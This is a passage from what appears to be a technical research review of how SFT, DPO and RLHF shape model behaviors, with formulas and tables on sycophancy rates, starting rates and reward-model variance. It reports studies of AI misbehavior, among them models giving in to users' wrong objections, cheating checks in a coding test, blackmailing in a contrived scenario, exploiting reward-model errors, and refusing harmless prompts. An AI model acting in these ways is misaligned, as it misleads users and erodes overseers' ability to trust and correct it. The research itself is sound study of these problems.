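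| Checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B | Gives in, no alternative named | Gives in, wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Final | 33.0% | 94.5% |

DPO more than doubled the rate at which the model gave in to objections that named no alternative answer. When the objection named a wrong answer, SFT had already brought the rate close to its maximum. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that always named an answer, sometimes with an invented citation to support it. DPO raised the log-odds of giving in by 0.14 on their test and by 1.17 on the objections that named no alternative. The same pair of checkpoints can therefore support the view that sycophancy begins in SFT or the view that it begins in DPO, depending on which objections are used.

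A further difficulty is that a model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs its initial preference for that answer. If a user's claim shifts two models by 2 units of log-odds towards a wrong answer, the one that initially favored the right answer by 1 unit will switch, but the one that favored it by 5 units will not.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured the initial lead and the shift separately, using multiple-choice questions on 13 checkpoints from five model lines. Training after the base model increased the lead two- to twentyfold. The trained models therefore switched answers less often than their base models when a prompt contained a wrong claim, although the claim influenced them no less.

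They also varied who made the claim. Base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of errors. Across ten such comparisons, four datasets and five pairs of base and released models, both models in a pair favored the same source in 196 of 200 cases, so deference to a claim in the prompt begins in pretraining.

When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers, while all the checkpoints trained from them gave in more often. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it was present after SFT, but DPO increased it, and it grew again in the final model. The researchers could not tell whether SFT introduced the behavior there, because they had excluded OLMo 2's base model, which stopped answering with a letter after the objection.

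These results seem to conflict with the high base-model scores in the first table, where base models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers. Differences in the objections probably explain much of the gap. Yao and colleagues found that the base model of Llama 3.1 gave up about half of its correct answers when the user named an alternative. Yang and colleagues also had base models continue a plain transcript and graded the text, while Yao and colleagues used a chat template and read the probability of each answer letter. The second method avoids grading errors but gives little evidence about longer responses, in which a model might reason its way back to the right answer.

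### Gemini without its later stages

All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) provides evidence from much larger ones. The company's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own data mixture. The team then compared these SFT-only models with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

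The tests covered unsafe responses to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, and choices in dilemmas about alignment. In a coding task, the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a fixed script, and a grader checked whether it cheated. The team also ran both the SFT-only and the production models on 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. It found the two sets of models "remarkably similar" across the tests, which it had not expected. It attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT together.

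The team does not extend this claim to other model families, and notes that future versions of Gemini may differ. The comparison also covers every later stage at once, so preference optimization could have changed a behavior that another stage then changed back. One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety training with reinforcement learning might be weak, and that the tests might miss the properties it does affect. Another asked how much of the effect comes from pretraining and how much from SFT. Answering that would require scores for the pretrained models as well.

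### What SFT adds to the model

Rosser and Lee looked more closely at that division in a 2026 study of Olmo 3 7B. They added a small set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, to the checkpoint from just before SFT and trained it on about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the SFT data. They tracked seven behaviors that had become more common after SFT, including using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

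They then tried to remove each behavior by deleting the examples most likely to cause it and training again. They ranked the examples using another language model, classifiers trained on internal activations, and influence estimates. Deleting the top 10% generally worked no better than deleting a random 10%, except for refusal. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet the model still validated feelings after the deletion. Even removing all bold markup from the training data did not reduce how often the model used bold.

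The ranking methods can work. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless examples. Training on the risky advice makes a model misbehave more broadly. The language model picked out 97% of the bad examples, and deleting the examples it picked cut the rate of misaligned responses from 18.7% to zero.

Narrow training data also brought most of the behaviors back. A model trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still leaned liberal and presented both sides. Bold formatting and validation of feelings returned less strongly, and refusal didn't increase. Refusal came back when the researchers expanded the coding data with the examples ranked highest for refusal.

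The researchers favor the explanation that the earlier checkpoint already contained these behaviors as parts of an assistant character, which almost any SFT data can bring out. Olmo 3's pretraining ends with a phase rich in instructions and reasoning, including data from Tülu 3. To check this explanation, they started the pre-SFT model's response with "Okay,". Every behavior except refusal moved toward its post-SFT level, and some reached it.

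The experiment used a light version of SFT. The resulting model gave usable assistant responses about half the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 Think model after SFT, so filtering might work differently at full scale. Still, refusal depended on specific examples in a way that general chat habits did not. Developers doing safety training therefore can't assume that a model will learn to refuse just because it learns the rest of the assistant character.

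SFT can also pass on the effects of earlier preference training, because developers often have a stronger, already trained model write the SFT responses. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) traced two odd traits of Gemini to responses written this way: doubting that the year is 2026 and blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario.

The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. Both traits, date confusion and blackmail, appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but largely did not with the original responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Replacing Gemini's responses on the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date removed the date confusion, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The same was true for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved roleplay.

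A checkpoint comparison would assign both traits to SFT, although the teacher model may have acquired them at any stage of its own training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem, since preference-trained models wrote much of their SFT data. They found that one dataset of human preferences activated the sycophancy direction less than either kind of training data. This is only weak evidence against human preferences as the original source, because the companies that built the teacher models do not publish their preference data.

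### Order and data

The order of the stages affects how much credit each one gets. Suppose a base model shows a behavior 20% of the time, either SFT or preference optimization alone would raise this to 80%, and both together would raise it to 85%. Whichever stage comes first, normally SFT, appears to add 60 percentage points, and the other appears to add 5.

Testing how much SFT contributes requires training the same model in different orders. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning, SFT, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. On reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning alone often matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The study did not involve preferences, but it shows that a later stage can sometimes produce changes usually credited to SFT.

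The training objective matters as well. Blank and colleagues gave Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint more SFT on the chosen responses from the preference data. The model then gave in to objections with no named alternative 21.3% of the time, up from 12.5%. DPO, which also used the rejected responses, raised the rate by more than twice as much.

A small effect from one preference dataset also doesn't mean that the method is weak. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath found that common preference datasets rarely changed the values a model had taken from SFT, but that the outcome depended on the data. This dependence is clearer in Tülu 3, whose own DPO data lowered the rate of giving in from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues instead trained the same SFT checkpoint with DPO on Olmo 3's preference data, the rate rose to 28.6%. It rose to 27.0% when they kept Tülu 3's prompts but took the chosen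 responses from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one.

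## How the starting rate of a behavior limits its change

DPO more than doubled how often Olmo 3 gave in to objections that named no other answer, but barely changed how often it gave in to objections that named a wrong answer. The second rate was already 97.5% and had almost no room to rise, so the starting rates might explain the difference. The formula for the ideal result of preference optimization can test this more exactly, because it predicts how far the same training pressure moves a behavior from any starting rate.

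### From reweighted responses to a change in rate

The ideal model is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived how this reweighting changes the rate of a behavior.

Take a single prompt, and let $p$ be the starting rate, the probability that the reference model's response shows the behavior. Let $m_1$ be the average weight of the reference model's responses that show the behavior, and $m_0$ the average weight of those that don't. $Z$ is the average weight of all responses:

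$$Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

After reweighting, responses with the behavior make up this share of the total:

$$p^* = \frac{p\,m_1}{Z}$$

Subtracting $p$ from both sides, and using $m_1 - Z = (1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, gives the change:

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The rate rises if responses with the behavior have a larger average weight than those without it, and falls if they have a smaller one. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at a starting rate of 50%, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks to about 0.01 at 1% and at 99%. Shapira and colleagues also prove a general version for properties that come in degrees, such as response length. In that version, the property's average changes by the covariance between the property and the weight, divided by $Z$.

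The odds follow a simpler rule:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The starting rate affects only the first factor on the right. The log-odds therefore shift by $\log(m_1/m_0)$ whatever the starting rate. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) applies this to a model that receives a reward $R$ whenever it picks an answer hinted at in the prompt. Training to the optimum adds $R/\beta$ to the log-odds of that answer and leaves the proportions among the other answers unchanged.

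### The same push from five starting rates

With $\beta = 0.5$, a constant reward gap of 0.55 between responses with and without a behavior would triple the odds of that behavior.

| Starting rate | Rate after training | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | +1.9 | +1.10 |
| 10% | 25.0% | +15.0 | +1.10 |
| 50% | 75.0% | +25.0 | +1.10 |
| 90% | 96.4% | +6.4 | +1.10 |
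| 99% | 99.7% | +0.7 | +1.10 |

In percentage points, the largest of these changes is more than 35 times the smallest, although training pushed equally hard in every row.

High and low starting rates limit the change for different reasons. A behavior that starts at 99% can rise by only one percentage point, however strong the reward. A behavior that starts at 1% could rise by 99 points, but few responses show it, so training has little to amplify. A stronger reward can overcome this shortage. If it multiplied the odds of the behavior by 1,000 instead of 3, the rate would go from 1% to 91%. When training discourages a behavior, the limits are reversed, and a behavior that starts at 1% can fall by only one point.

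Shapira and colleagues observe that a model confident in its own knowledge should become only slightly more sycophantic, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. This holds for moderate rewards, but strong rewards may still make the model much more sycophantic.

In theory, a behavior's starting rate affects how many percentage points it changes by, but not how much its log-odds change. Within one training run, $\beta$ is fixed, so if the log-odds of two behaviors change by different amounts, the difference must come from the rewards.

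By this test, starting rates don't explain the Olmo 3 results. DPO multiplied the odds of giving in by 3.2 when the objection named no alternative. When the objection did name one, the same factor would have raised the rate of giving in from 97.5% to 99.2%. That rate fell slightly instead, which a ceiling can't explain because it only limits increases.

An older experiment lets us compare five benchmarks within one run. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model against a 32-billion-parameter reward model, which they had trained on both preferences and labels for correct answers.

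| Benchmark | SFT | After PPO | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0% | 24.3% | +3.3 | +0.19 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8% | 32.6% | +4.8 | +0.23 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.2% | 53.5% | +5.3 | +0.21 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.4% | 70.4% | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 85.3% | 86.5% | +1.2 | +0.10 |

The first three benchmarks fit the formula well, with gains that range from 3.3 to 5.3 points but are nearly equal in log-odds. The close fit may be partly luck, since GPQA has only a few hundred questions. Headroom doesn't explain the MMLU result, because MMLU had twice as much room to improve as GSM8K and its score fell. Hou and colleagues note that MMLU scores depend heavily on pretraining, which suggests that the reward had little to select for there.

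The size of the push depends on more than the average reward, because the weight grows exponentially with reward and a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. In one version, every response that agrees with a user's false claim has a reward of 1, while 99% of the corrections have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, and with $\beta = 2$ it rises from 50% to 60%. But with $\beta = 0.5$ it falls from 50% to 3%, because the few corrections with a reward of 5 now outweigh all other responses.

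Shapira and colleagues also tested whether rewards predict the direction of change. They divided prompts according to whether a reward model gave higher average scores to agreement or to correction. For each prompt, they had an SFT model write several responses and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more responses per prompt, sycophancy rose on the first group and fell on the second. This supports the formula's prediction about direction but doesn't show whether the size of the change follows $p(1-p)$.

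### Differences between prompts

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, while a benchmark score averages over many. Tripling the odds on every prompt can raise a 50% average by very different amounts, depending on how the starting rates vary between prompts.

| Starting rates behind a 50% average | Average after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every prompt | 75.0% | +25.0 |
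| 10% on half, 90% on half | 60.7% | +10.7 |
| 1% on half, 99% on half | 51.3% | +1.3 |
| 0% on half, 100% on half | 50.0% | 0 |

In the last row, the model shows the behavior every time on half of the prompts and never on the other half. The average rate is 50 points below the maximum, but reweighting can't raise it, because the first half is already at 100% and the second half has no responses with the behavior to give more weight to.

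For a small reward gap $d$ that is the same on every prompt, the change in the benchmark score is approximately

$$\frac{d}{\beta}\,\big[\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p)\,\big]$$

where $\bar p$ is the average starting rate and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the starting rate across prompts. The more the prompts differ, the less the score can move.

Converting the average to log-odds doesn't solve this problem. In the second row, the average moved by only 0.44 in log-odds, although every prompt moved by 1.10. A researcher who had only the two averages would underestimate the effect of training by more than half. To avoid this, researchers can sample many responses to each prompt and compare the changes prompt by prompt.

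*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a model in nearly this condition, though the rewards came from automatic checks rather than preferences. On a set of hard tasks, the base model could have gained at most 69.1 points. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) added 51.9 points, and reinforcement learning then added 0.22 of the remaining 17.2. On tasks unlike the training data, SFT added 51.5 of a possible 66.0 points, and reinforcement learning added 0.33 of the remaining 14.5.

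The study attributes the small gains to errors that repeated across samples. When the model failed a task, it usually missed the same objective in the same way on every attempt, so reinforcement learning had no better attempt to reinforce. Room for improvement alone would not have predicted such small gains. The base model had much more room to improve, but it gained only 1.6 points on the hard tasks and 3.0 on the unfamiliar ones when reinforcement learning was applied directly to it, without SFT.

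Researchers often measure the effect of a hint, such as a user's opinion, by comparing a trained model's answers with and without it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* splits this difference into the hint's effect on the base model, plus the change that training causes on the hinted prompt, minus the change it causes on the unhinted one. Suppose the hint adds 1.0 to the base model's log-odds for the suggested answer, and training adds 1.5 on the hinted prompt and 0.5 on the unhinted one. The measured effect of the hint then grows from 1.0 to 2.0, although training raised the log-odds on the hinted prompt by 1.5. The starting rate in the formula is the rate on the hinted prompt.

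### Why rare behaviors are hard to reinforce

At the ideal optimum, a behavior that starts at 0.1% gets the same log-odds shift as any other. But reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, and a behavior with a 0.1% rate appears on average once in 1,000 responses. Training runs usually sample far fewer per prompt. Hou and colleagues recommended four to eight, because the gains from additional samples soon leveled off.

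With eight samples, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is $1 - (1-p)^8$:

| Starting rate | Prompts on which the behavior appears |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% |

When none of the responses sampled for a prompt show a behavior, training on that prompt provides no direct information about it. This makes rare bad behaviors hard to remove. A harmful response with a 0.1% rate goes unpenalized on more than 99% of prompts, and Jones and colleagues found that low but nonzero rates are common.

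Training can sometimes increase even a rare behavior. A behavior that appears in one of every 1,000 samples would appear about 800 times in a run with 100,000 prompts and eight samples each, and what the model learns on those prompts can carry over to others. As the behavior becomes more common, training reinforces it faster.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the starting rate by changing it before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned some copies of each model to produce a particular movie quote more often and others to suppress it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for producing the quote, with a small penalty for extra text.

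| Model | Starting rate | After reinforcement learning | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quote made common | 14.04% | 98.7% | +6.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quote made common | 7.96% | 92.5% | +5.0 |
| All four models tested, quote suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% | none |

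At the ideal optimum, the same reward and penalty would produce the same log-odds shift in every model with a nonzero starting rate. Instead, both smaller models shifted much more when their starting rate was higher. The comparison within each model is the most informative, because the unmodified models also differ in size and pretraining. Even Qwen2-7B, which eventually produced the quote almost every time, made no visible progress for about 40 training steps.

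Clay and colleagues found that giving partial credit for how closely a response's text matched the quote raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate from 0.48% to 48.8% and Qwen2-1.5B's from 0.31% to 7.0%. They found a larger effect on a problem from AIME, a US mathematics competition, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 10.2%, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%.

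Clay and colleagues conclude that training with an accurate and sufficiently detailed reward can instill behaviors a model almost never shows. But in all their successful cases, the behavior began at a measurable rate. In the suppressed models, the rate stayed at zero even with partial credit. On the AIME problem, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, the most an incomplete solution could earn, but the model never gave the right answer.

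These experiments used RL with verifiable rewards. Training with a preference-trained reward model is closer to the partial-credit setup, because every response gets a graded score. The sampling limit therefore probably matters less for behaviors that come in degrees, such as warmth or length, than for all-or-nothing ones. Graded scores help only if they differ enough between responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that training is slow when a reward model gives a model's responses similar scores, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate.

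Research on reasoning models also finds that reinforcement learning mostly builds on what a model can already do. Bansal and colleagues found that the share of problems a base model solved at least once in several attempts predicted how well it did after reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at the points in a response where training had changed the next-token probabilities most. With one training algorithm, about 5% of the new top-choice tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model, and with another, almost none did.

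Even with that result, whole responses could still have been rare at the start. A response that depends on ten successive choices, each with a 10% probability, has a starting probability of one in ten billion. If training can raise the probability of each choice separately, it can make such a response common without ever promoting a very unlikely token. This may be why giving credit for intermediate steps worked so well on the AIME problem.

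### Preference training without the sampling limit

DPO on a fixed dataset partly avoids the sampling limit, because the preferred responses can come from another model or a person. The data can then include behaviors the model being trained would almost never produce itself, although its starting point still affects what it learns from them.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, 2026) removed the limit more completely. Their questions describe everyday decisions and offer two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural-value dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with RLHF to favor one side. In the RLHF runs, they calculated the reward and the KL penalty from the probabilities of both options, so an unlikely option contributed to training without the model having to sample it.

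On all six dimensions, training toward either side made that side increasingly dominant, even when the original model had leaned the other way. The effect extended to subjects absent from training. Training can therefore overcome a low starting rate when it consistently rewards one option and always includes that option in the calculation.

However, the measure makes changes look more abrupt than they are, because it is the share of questions on which the trained option has the higher probability. A question on which that option rises from 49% to 51% counts as fully changed, while one on which it rises from 5% to 40% counts as unchanged. The starting rate still determines how soon each question counts as changed, as the initial lead did in Yao and colleagues' sycophancy tests.

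### Do larger models change less?

Larger models usually start with higher scores, so if headroom limits gains, they should gain fewer points from the same training. In 2024, Hou and colleagues trained models of 9 to 200 billion parameters with a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model. Across MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA, the average gain fell from 4.4 points for the smallest model to 1.9 for the largest.

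Headroom alone could produce that drop only if the largest model had very little of it. The smallest model started at an average of 32.3%, so its gain was about 0.2 in log-odds. If all questions were equally difficult for the largest model, it would have had to start at about 88% for the same shift to add only 1.9 points. An SFT model from 2024 is very unlikely to have scored that high on these benchmarks. Differences between questions could explain some of the rest of the drop, since a larger model may answer more of them consistently right or consistently wrong.

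Hou and colleagues suspect inaccurate reward models. One of their comparisons supports this because it held the starting point fixed. The 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model's average over the five benchmarks rose by 1.6 points with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and by 2.8 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. A reward model that is barely adequate for improving a small model may be even less useful for improving a large one.

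In a later experiment on creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new pairs of responses for a judge to compare. The judge always had 4 billion parameters. A separate 32-billion-parameter model rated the resulting stories on the Elo scale, which has no upper limit. Elo is a form of log-odds in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

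With a judge that gave only its verdict, the best ratings rose with model size, from 1,013 for the smallest model to 1,488 at 4 billion parameters and 1,736 at 8 billion. These ratings measure how well the models wrote after training, not how much they improved. The larger models probably wrote better stories before training too, so the ratings don't contradict Hou and colleagues.

When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the larger models' ratings peaked earlier and then declined. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter model at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not test this. Whether or not they are right, the quality of the feedback limited the larger models' improvement,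 and headroom does not explain that limit.

### Where real training departs from the optimum

The formula describes the end point of training with exact rewards, unlimited time, and a model that can represent any set of probabilities. Real training stops much earlier, which further reduces the change in behaviors that start out very rare or very common.

In a simple model that can adjust the probability of each response separately, ordinary policy-gradient training raises a response's score in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If the difference in reward between responses with and without a behavior is constant, the behavior's log-odds change at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current probability. The log-odds of a behavior that starts at 1% therefore initially change about 25 times more slowly than those of one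 that starts at 50%. Some algorithms, including the version of PPO that Hou and colleagues used, divide rewards by their standard deviation across the responses to a prompt. If only the behavior affects the reward, this reduces the difference to a factor of about five. Language models share parameters across responses, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why unequal log-odds shifts after a short run don't prove that the rewards differed.

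Competition between responses can make the best response less likely even while the average reward rises, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. In their example, the best response starts with a probability of at least one in six. A good but suboptimal response can grow faster early in training if it is more common, taking probability away from the best one. Once the best response is rare, the training signal that would make it more likely again almost vanishes, and recovery can take exponentially many steps.

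The best response can become very rare during training even when every update is calculated exactly, so sampling more responses would not prevent it. A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent it either, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal result also lets the best response become very rare before pulling the model back. The proof concerns a constructed problem with one prompt. Huang and colleagues expect the same in language models but do not measure how often it happens.

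Resetting the reference model can help a rare behavior change more. Developers periodically replace the reference, originally the SFT checkpoint, with the latest version of the model. Each round can then use a strong penalty and make a modest change, and these changes compound. If each round triples the odds of a behavior, five rounds take it from 1% to 71%, while a single round with the original reference would stop at 2.9%. Developers of some reasoning models, including DeepSeek, already reset the reference. For such models, a behavior's rate in the SFT checkpoint is a weak predictor of how far it can eventually move.

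Researchers can estimate the ideal result without training a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model and reweights them by their rewards. The paper uses this method to predict average reward, but it could also predict the rate of each behavior. Because the prediction already accounts for the starting rates and the rewards, a large gap between it and the rate after training would suggest that the optimization process was responsible. The method also has a sampling limit, though a much lower one. A sample of 8,192 responses will almost certainly include a behavior with a 0.1% rate, but will miss one with a 0.001% rate on about 92% of prompts.

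## What the reward model can and cannot tell apart

When training to the optimum shifts two behaviors by different amounts in log-odds, it does so because their rewards differ, and in RLHF those rewards come from the reward model. How far a behavior moves depends on the reward model's accuracy, which is how developers usually judge it, and on two other properties.

A reward model's ranking accuracy on a behavior is how often it scores the better response higher when one response in a pair has the behavior and the other doesn't. The reward gap is the average difference between the two scores. Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the model being trained gives to a prompt.

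Suppose a reward model slightly favors responses that use the date format a user asked for, and its scores are very consistent. On other prompts, it strongly favors responses that correct a false claim, but its scores vary a lot between responses. The table assumes bell-shaped scores, a starting rate of 50% and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Behavior | Reward gap | Standard deviation within each group | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Rate after training |
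|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the requested date format | 0.1 | 0.02 | over 99.9% | 0.003 | 55% |
| Correcting a false claim | 1.0 | 1.0 | 76% | 1.25 | 88% |

Training changes the second behavior far more, although the reward model gets about a quarter of those pairs wrong.

For a behavior with starting rate $p$ and reward gap $d$, the variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = p(1-p)\,d^2 + s^2$$

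Here $s^2$ is the average variance among responses that are alike on this behavior. If the model corrected false claims only 1% of the time, the behavior would account for about 1% of the total variance. The rest would come from other differences between responses, such as length or tone, and early training would mostly act on those.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Low reward variance slows training because updates shrink as the likely responses get more similar rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. The proof also rules out training that starts slowly and then suddenly speeds up, because low variance limits how quickly the gradient can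 grow.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't determine how quickly training changes behavior, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and not on the gaps between them. A reward model could rank every response correctly but give almost identical scores to all the responses the model being trained is likely to write, and training would then be slow. If a reward model ranked nearly every pair wrongly but scored one good response much higher than the rest, training would quickly make that response common, provided the model being trained already produced it often enough.

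For the same reason, a reward model that works for one language model can fail for another. Two reward models, A and B, might each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A language model that often writes A's high-scoring response but almost never writes B's will learn quickly from A and hardly at all from B. The reverse is true for a language model that often writes B's high-scoring response but almost never writes A's.

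To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five others on ArmoRM's judgments of response pairs, which came from Pythia, an existing dataset, or a mixture of the two. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale.

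| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from Pythia's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the dataset's pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed scores raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse, as Pythia began to exploit their errors.

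After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and overall accuracy. These correlations are based on only six reward models, and the negative one is partly due to the deliberately compressed model.

In a second experiment, the researchers used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models. The best reward model depended on the language model being trained. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the highest variance and the largest increase in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for these to lead to higher true quality.

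Multiplying every reward by a constant would raise the variance, but it would also amplify the noise from training on a limited number of samples. In preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards didn't change the results. DPO doesn't sample responses and score them, so low reward variance can't slow it in this way.

Some errors in a reward model can speed up training. Huang and colleagues showed that a good but suboptimal response can crowd out the best one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues reproduced this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), using a small simulation where the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre response started out more common, training first concentrated on it and stalled. When the researchers changed its reward to an incorrect −1, training concentrated directly on the best response. This error would lower the reward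 model's accuracy score even though it helped training.

Shang and colleagues also found that two equally rewarded behaviors can change by very different amounts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow pairs of instructions, one of which might be to start the response with a verb, and used automatic checks to score its responses. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both instructions could instead teach it both.

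Clay and colleagues found that partial credit helped models learn rare behaviors. Shang and colleagues also found cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Partial credit seems to help when the partly correct responses lead towards the full behavior rather than compete with it.

### How rater bias becomes a reward gap

A reward gap can also favor the wrong behavior. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in favor of sycophancy back to the people who compare responses. Only pairs in which one response agrees with a user's false claim and the other corrects it directly reveal which of the two raters prefer. Call the agreeing response $y_1$ and the correcting one $y_0$. The mixed-pair statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement:

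$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

The average is over agreeing and correcting responses from the reference model. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference in reward, so $B$ is the average reward gap.

A mild bias among raters can become a strong one in the model if the KL penalty is weak. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time on every such pair, which gives a reward gap of 0.41. At the optimum, an agreement rate of 20% would rise to 36% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 94% with $\beta = 0.1$.

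Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the gap is negative, because the log-odds give extra weight to lopsided comparisons. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Raters would still choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but $B$ would be about −0.09, and the reward model would score corrections higher on average.

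The link between raters and rewards weakens further when no set of scores, one per response, can explain the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that the gap is still positive whenever $B$ is large enough compared with the reward model's error on these pairs.

Raters might favor agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also compares the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this and suggest that having other people compare the responses would reduce sycophancy.

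To find out how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

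These figures measure how often the gap favors agreement, but not how large it is. The instructions also produced equal numbers of agreeing and correcting responses, but without them a model might almost never write one of the two kinds.

Shapira and colleagues ran a best-of-N test, which kept the highest-scoring of several responses. The gaps that predicted the direction of change came from a different model's responses, so the prediction did not rely on the same samples. They also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its SFT version across all prompts combined. This can happen even if most gaps favor correction, because the change on each prompt also depends on the size of the gap and the starting rate.

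In Yang and colleagues' tests, increases and decreases in sycophancy nearly canceled out at the preference stage, and mixed gaps might also help explain why. The models they tested had no separate reward model, so the gaps would have to come from the preference pairs.

### Accuracy by domain

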